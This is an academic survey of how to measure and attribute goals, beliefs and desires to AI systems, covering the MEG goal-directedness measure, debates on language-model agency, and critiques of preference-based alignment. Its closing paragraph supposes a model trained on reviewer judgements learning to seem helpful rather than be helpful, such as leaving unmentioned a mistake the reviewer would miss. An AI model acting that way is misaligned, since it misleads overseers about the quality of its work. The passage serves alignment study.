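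MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat having a goal as a matter of degree. They measure how much better we can predict what a system does by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random. For a single decision between n actions, the measure is

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log p(action) − log (1/n)].

The average is over what the system actually does, and p(action) is the probability we would predict for each action if the system pursued the utility function with a degree of competence β. This probability is proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), the formula for noisy rationality. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β increases, the best action becomes more and more likely. For several decisions, we add up the terms in brackets before averaging. (MEG stands for maximum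 entropy goal-directedness. The predictions assume as little as possible about the system beyond how much utility it achieves.)

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1.

1. With competence β, the predicted probability of running towards the cheese is exp(β) ÷ [exp(β) + exp(−β)]. The best prediction is 0.8, which we get by setting β to log 2, since 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.
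2. The average log probability of what the mouse does is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
3. A random guess would give log 0.5 = −0.69.
4. The difference is 0.19, so that is the mouse's score.

Other mice would score as follows:

| How often the mouse runs towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that always runs towards it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score could be given a minus sign when β is negative. The measure would still take the utility function as given, so it wouldn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of distinguishing an agent that pursues a goal from one that pursues the opposite and fails.

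The measure is trivial unless we restrict what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend on the mouse's own movements, any mouse that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score, and so does the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. They also prove that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect. A language model answering a survey can't affect whether anyone receives a parrot, so by this measure its answers are no evidence that it is pursuing parrots.

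MacDermott and colleagues also tested their measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they made the target area larger, the best policies became less goal-directed with respect to the true reward, because hitting an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. But these policies always headed for the nearest part of the target, so they still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching those squares. A different utility function may therefore predict a system's behaviour better than the true reward does, even when the system performs perfectly on that reward.

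Ends are also hard to distinguish from means this way. Suppose a mouse can affect whether it is hungry tomorrow only by getting cheese today. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the mouse scores at least as highly for getting cheese as for avoiding hunger, even if it wants the cheese only to avoid hunger.

The scores also depend on the situations studied. In CoinRun's training levels, an agent would score the same for reaching the coin as for reaching the right-hand end, because it never did one without the other. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that true goals might keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, as the third working test requires. They also hoped to apply the measure to utility functions that depend on a network's internal states, so that it would no longer depend only on behaviour.

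Others doubt that behaviour could ever settle whether a system is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) recalls an old dispute about whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents, and proposes to study such systems as if they were agents without deciding whether they really are. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. These papers, like Dennett, treat the intentional stance as optional. Someone who wants to know what a particular AI system is pursuing will still need a reason to prefer one interpretation to another.

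### Libraries and librarians

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that language models have no beliefs or desires because they are cultural technologies that pass on what people have written. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare only because the original did, and on this view a model's sentences also get their reference from people's sentences. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the view can account even for new sentences, because a model can take both the words and the way they fit together from human writing.

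New names are harder to explain. Suppose a model writes a computer program, names it Tidewash, and later warns that Tidewash has a bug. The name seems to refer to the program, but it can't have inherited this reference from earlier writing, because nobody had used it for that program before. The explanation would be simple if the model had intended to name the program.

Interpretationists can accept this explanation fairly easily. On their view, a model can have intentions without being conscious or containing any particular kind of inner state, as long as attributing those intentions to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have these attitudes. But an intention to name a program can begin and end within one conversation, so this is only weak evidence that a model has lasting aims.

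### A board without a goal

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world. They cite Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on lists of Othello moves without describing the rules or the board, then trained a second program to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or blank. The second program was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite studies in which models' outputs depended on their internal representations.

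A representation of the board is more like a belief than a desire, though. The Othello model had learned to continue games, and it could have kept track of every square without trying to win. To find a goal inside a system, researchers would have to identify a state that represents an outcome and see what happens when they change it. Suppose they altered a state they thought represented the CoinRun agent's destination. If the agent then navigated skilfully to a different place, that would be good evidence that they had found its goal. If it fell into the lava, they would have learned only that the state was needed for playing the game, much like the brain region that experimenters switched off in mice.

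Goldstein and Levinstein find the question about action harder to answer. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, divide a task into parts, write code, test it and try something else when a plan fails. Although it is natural to say that such an agent wants to finish the job, its goals come from the user's instructions, it may start each session with no memory of the last, and its behaviour has several sources that may conflict, including its training and its prompt. Raphaël Millière argues that current training methods produce only shallow tendencies, which depend on the wording of a prompt.

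The user's having supplied the goal seems the least troubling of these points, since an employee can take on her manager's goal and let it guide her work for months. Instability is more serious, and Goldstein and Levinstein agree that it may be the biggest threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change in a prompt's wording leads a model to behave quite differently, its actions may not serve any single goal.

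A language model may try to win at chess in one session and write a poem in another. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent with its own goal, or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the behaviour. The second idea needs to be specific, because almost any answer could count as an attempt to please someone. It would have to predict what a model does when pleasing the user conflicts with something else, such as telling her that her code doesn't work.

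The first reply changes which thing we are asking about. If each conversation contains its own agent, the model as a whole may have no objective even if the agent in every conversation has one. A paper by Patrick Butlin and others (abstract on PhilPeople) is about which of these things, if any, we should count as a mind. The candidates include the instance of a model running in a conversation and the persona, or character, that the model adopts. The paper draws on research into "persona vectors", which link such characters to patterns of activity inside the network.

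### More than representing a goal

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini make a stronger case for desires in language agents, which combine a language model with other components for interacting with its surroundings. According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, they argue that several leading theories of mind suggest such agents have beliefs and desires. They conclude that there is a significant chance that some existing systems have wellbeing, since on some theories a life goes well if it satisfies the desires of the one living it. The slides contrast this with Butlin's view that many language agents really are agents, but that a desire has to play a much richer role than representing a goal.

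Butlin sets a higher bar for desire than for agency. He argued in an earlier paper that even hunger is only a basic drive. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because this training is sensitive to what a system's outputs bring about. He argues that systems trained by supervised learning are not agents, since they are taught to produce the right output for each example. He has also argued that a reinforcement learning system that uses a model of its environment to look ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. On this view, it makes a difference whether a language model learned only to predict text or also learned from rewards for how its answers turned out.

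According to the abstract of Butlin's chapter "Desire in AI", reinforcement learning resembles the kinds of learning associated with human and animal desires. That similarity matters most on Schroeder's reward-learning theory, though a network no longer learns from rewards in this way once its training ends. An action-based theory doesn't require such learning. On a pleasure-based theory, we would need evidence of feeling, which neither a representation nor a successful plan provides. The chapter also uses AI systems to test proposed conditions for desire, since these systems may have some features of human desire without the others.

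Shea writes about agency rather than desire, and the condition he sets for it is coherence. He calls a system outcome-directed if its behaviour tends to bring about certain results, and goal-directed if it does so through real inner representations. The more capable a goal-directed system becomes, the more it needs coherence, because more complicated ways of choosing give it more opportunities to undermine itself. A coding agent might speed up a program in the morning, then slow it down again in the afternoon to make the code easier to read. Each change could be very well planned, but together they would achieve very little.

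Shea requires an agent to have some mechanism for weighing goals against one another in a fairly stable way. Engineers will have to build this mechanism into their systems or produce it by training. He doesn't require perfect consistency, since he thinks substantial incoherence is normal in people.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Besides working out what an AI system is pursuing, AI alignment researchers need a view about what it should pursue, and they often state that view in terms of human preferences. For example, they might ask people to compare pairs of answers from a language model, fit a reward function to the comparisons, and train the model to score well on it. They tend to describe goal misgeneralization as a mismatch between the utility function the system has learned and the one people intended.

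Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this approach rests on a cluster of doubtful assumptions, which they call preferentism:

- People's behaviour is well described as maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, at least approximately.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and we should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
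- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as far as possible.
- One that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to modelling people as noisy maximisers of a utility function, partly because people don't choose that way. They also think that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a utility function leaves out most of what someone cares about. A person choosing between the army and the church, for example, may have no common scale for weighing her values, but a reward function fitted to her choices would supply one anyway. They accept that such a function can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make these trade-offs.

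"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" rejects expected utility as a standard because rational agents needn't meet it, and because it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. It suggests that we could instead build tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent within a task but can't be represented by a single utility function. Since people's preferences also change over time and vary with context, the paper proposes that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should behave as a good assistant would, and everyone with a stake in its behavior should have a say in what counts as good.

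Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods confuse judgements about a particular standard with preferences about everything at once. The two seem clearly to differ when someone wants her own assistant to lie for her but still judges that a good assistant wouldn't. This example counts against a reply that a defender of preferentism could make, which is that people would have to choose these standards and would presumably choose the ones they prefer.

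The preferentist could also point out that a utility function can represent any standard, by giving 1 to every history in which the assistant meets the standard and 0 to the rest. But this is true only for the same reason that the twitching robot counted as a maximiser, and developers can't use it to work out what the standard should be.

Modest systems limited to particular roles might not last if systems that pursue results across many tasks are more useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that agents can avoid being exploited through bad trades without having preferences that fit into a single utility function, but competition between companies could still favour systems with broader aims.

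Choosing a better target wouldn't prevent goal misgeneralization, either. Suppose developers agree on what makes a good assistant and reward a model whenever reviewers judge that it has behaved like one. If being helpful and seeming helpful always go together in the cases the reviewers see, the rewards are consistent with either goal, just as they were with both reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. The developers would need cases in which being helpful differs from seeming helpful, such as a mistake in the model's work that the reviewer would never notice unless the model mentioned it.
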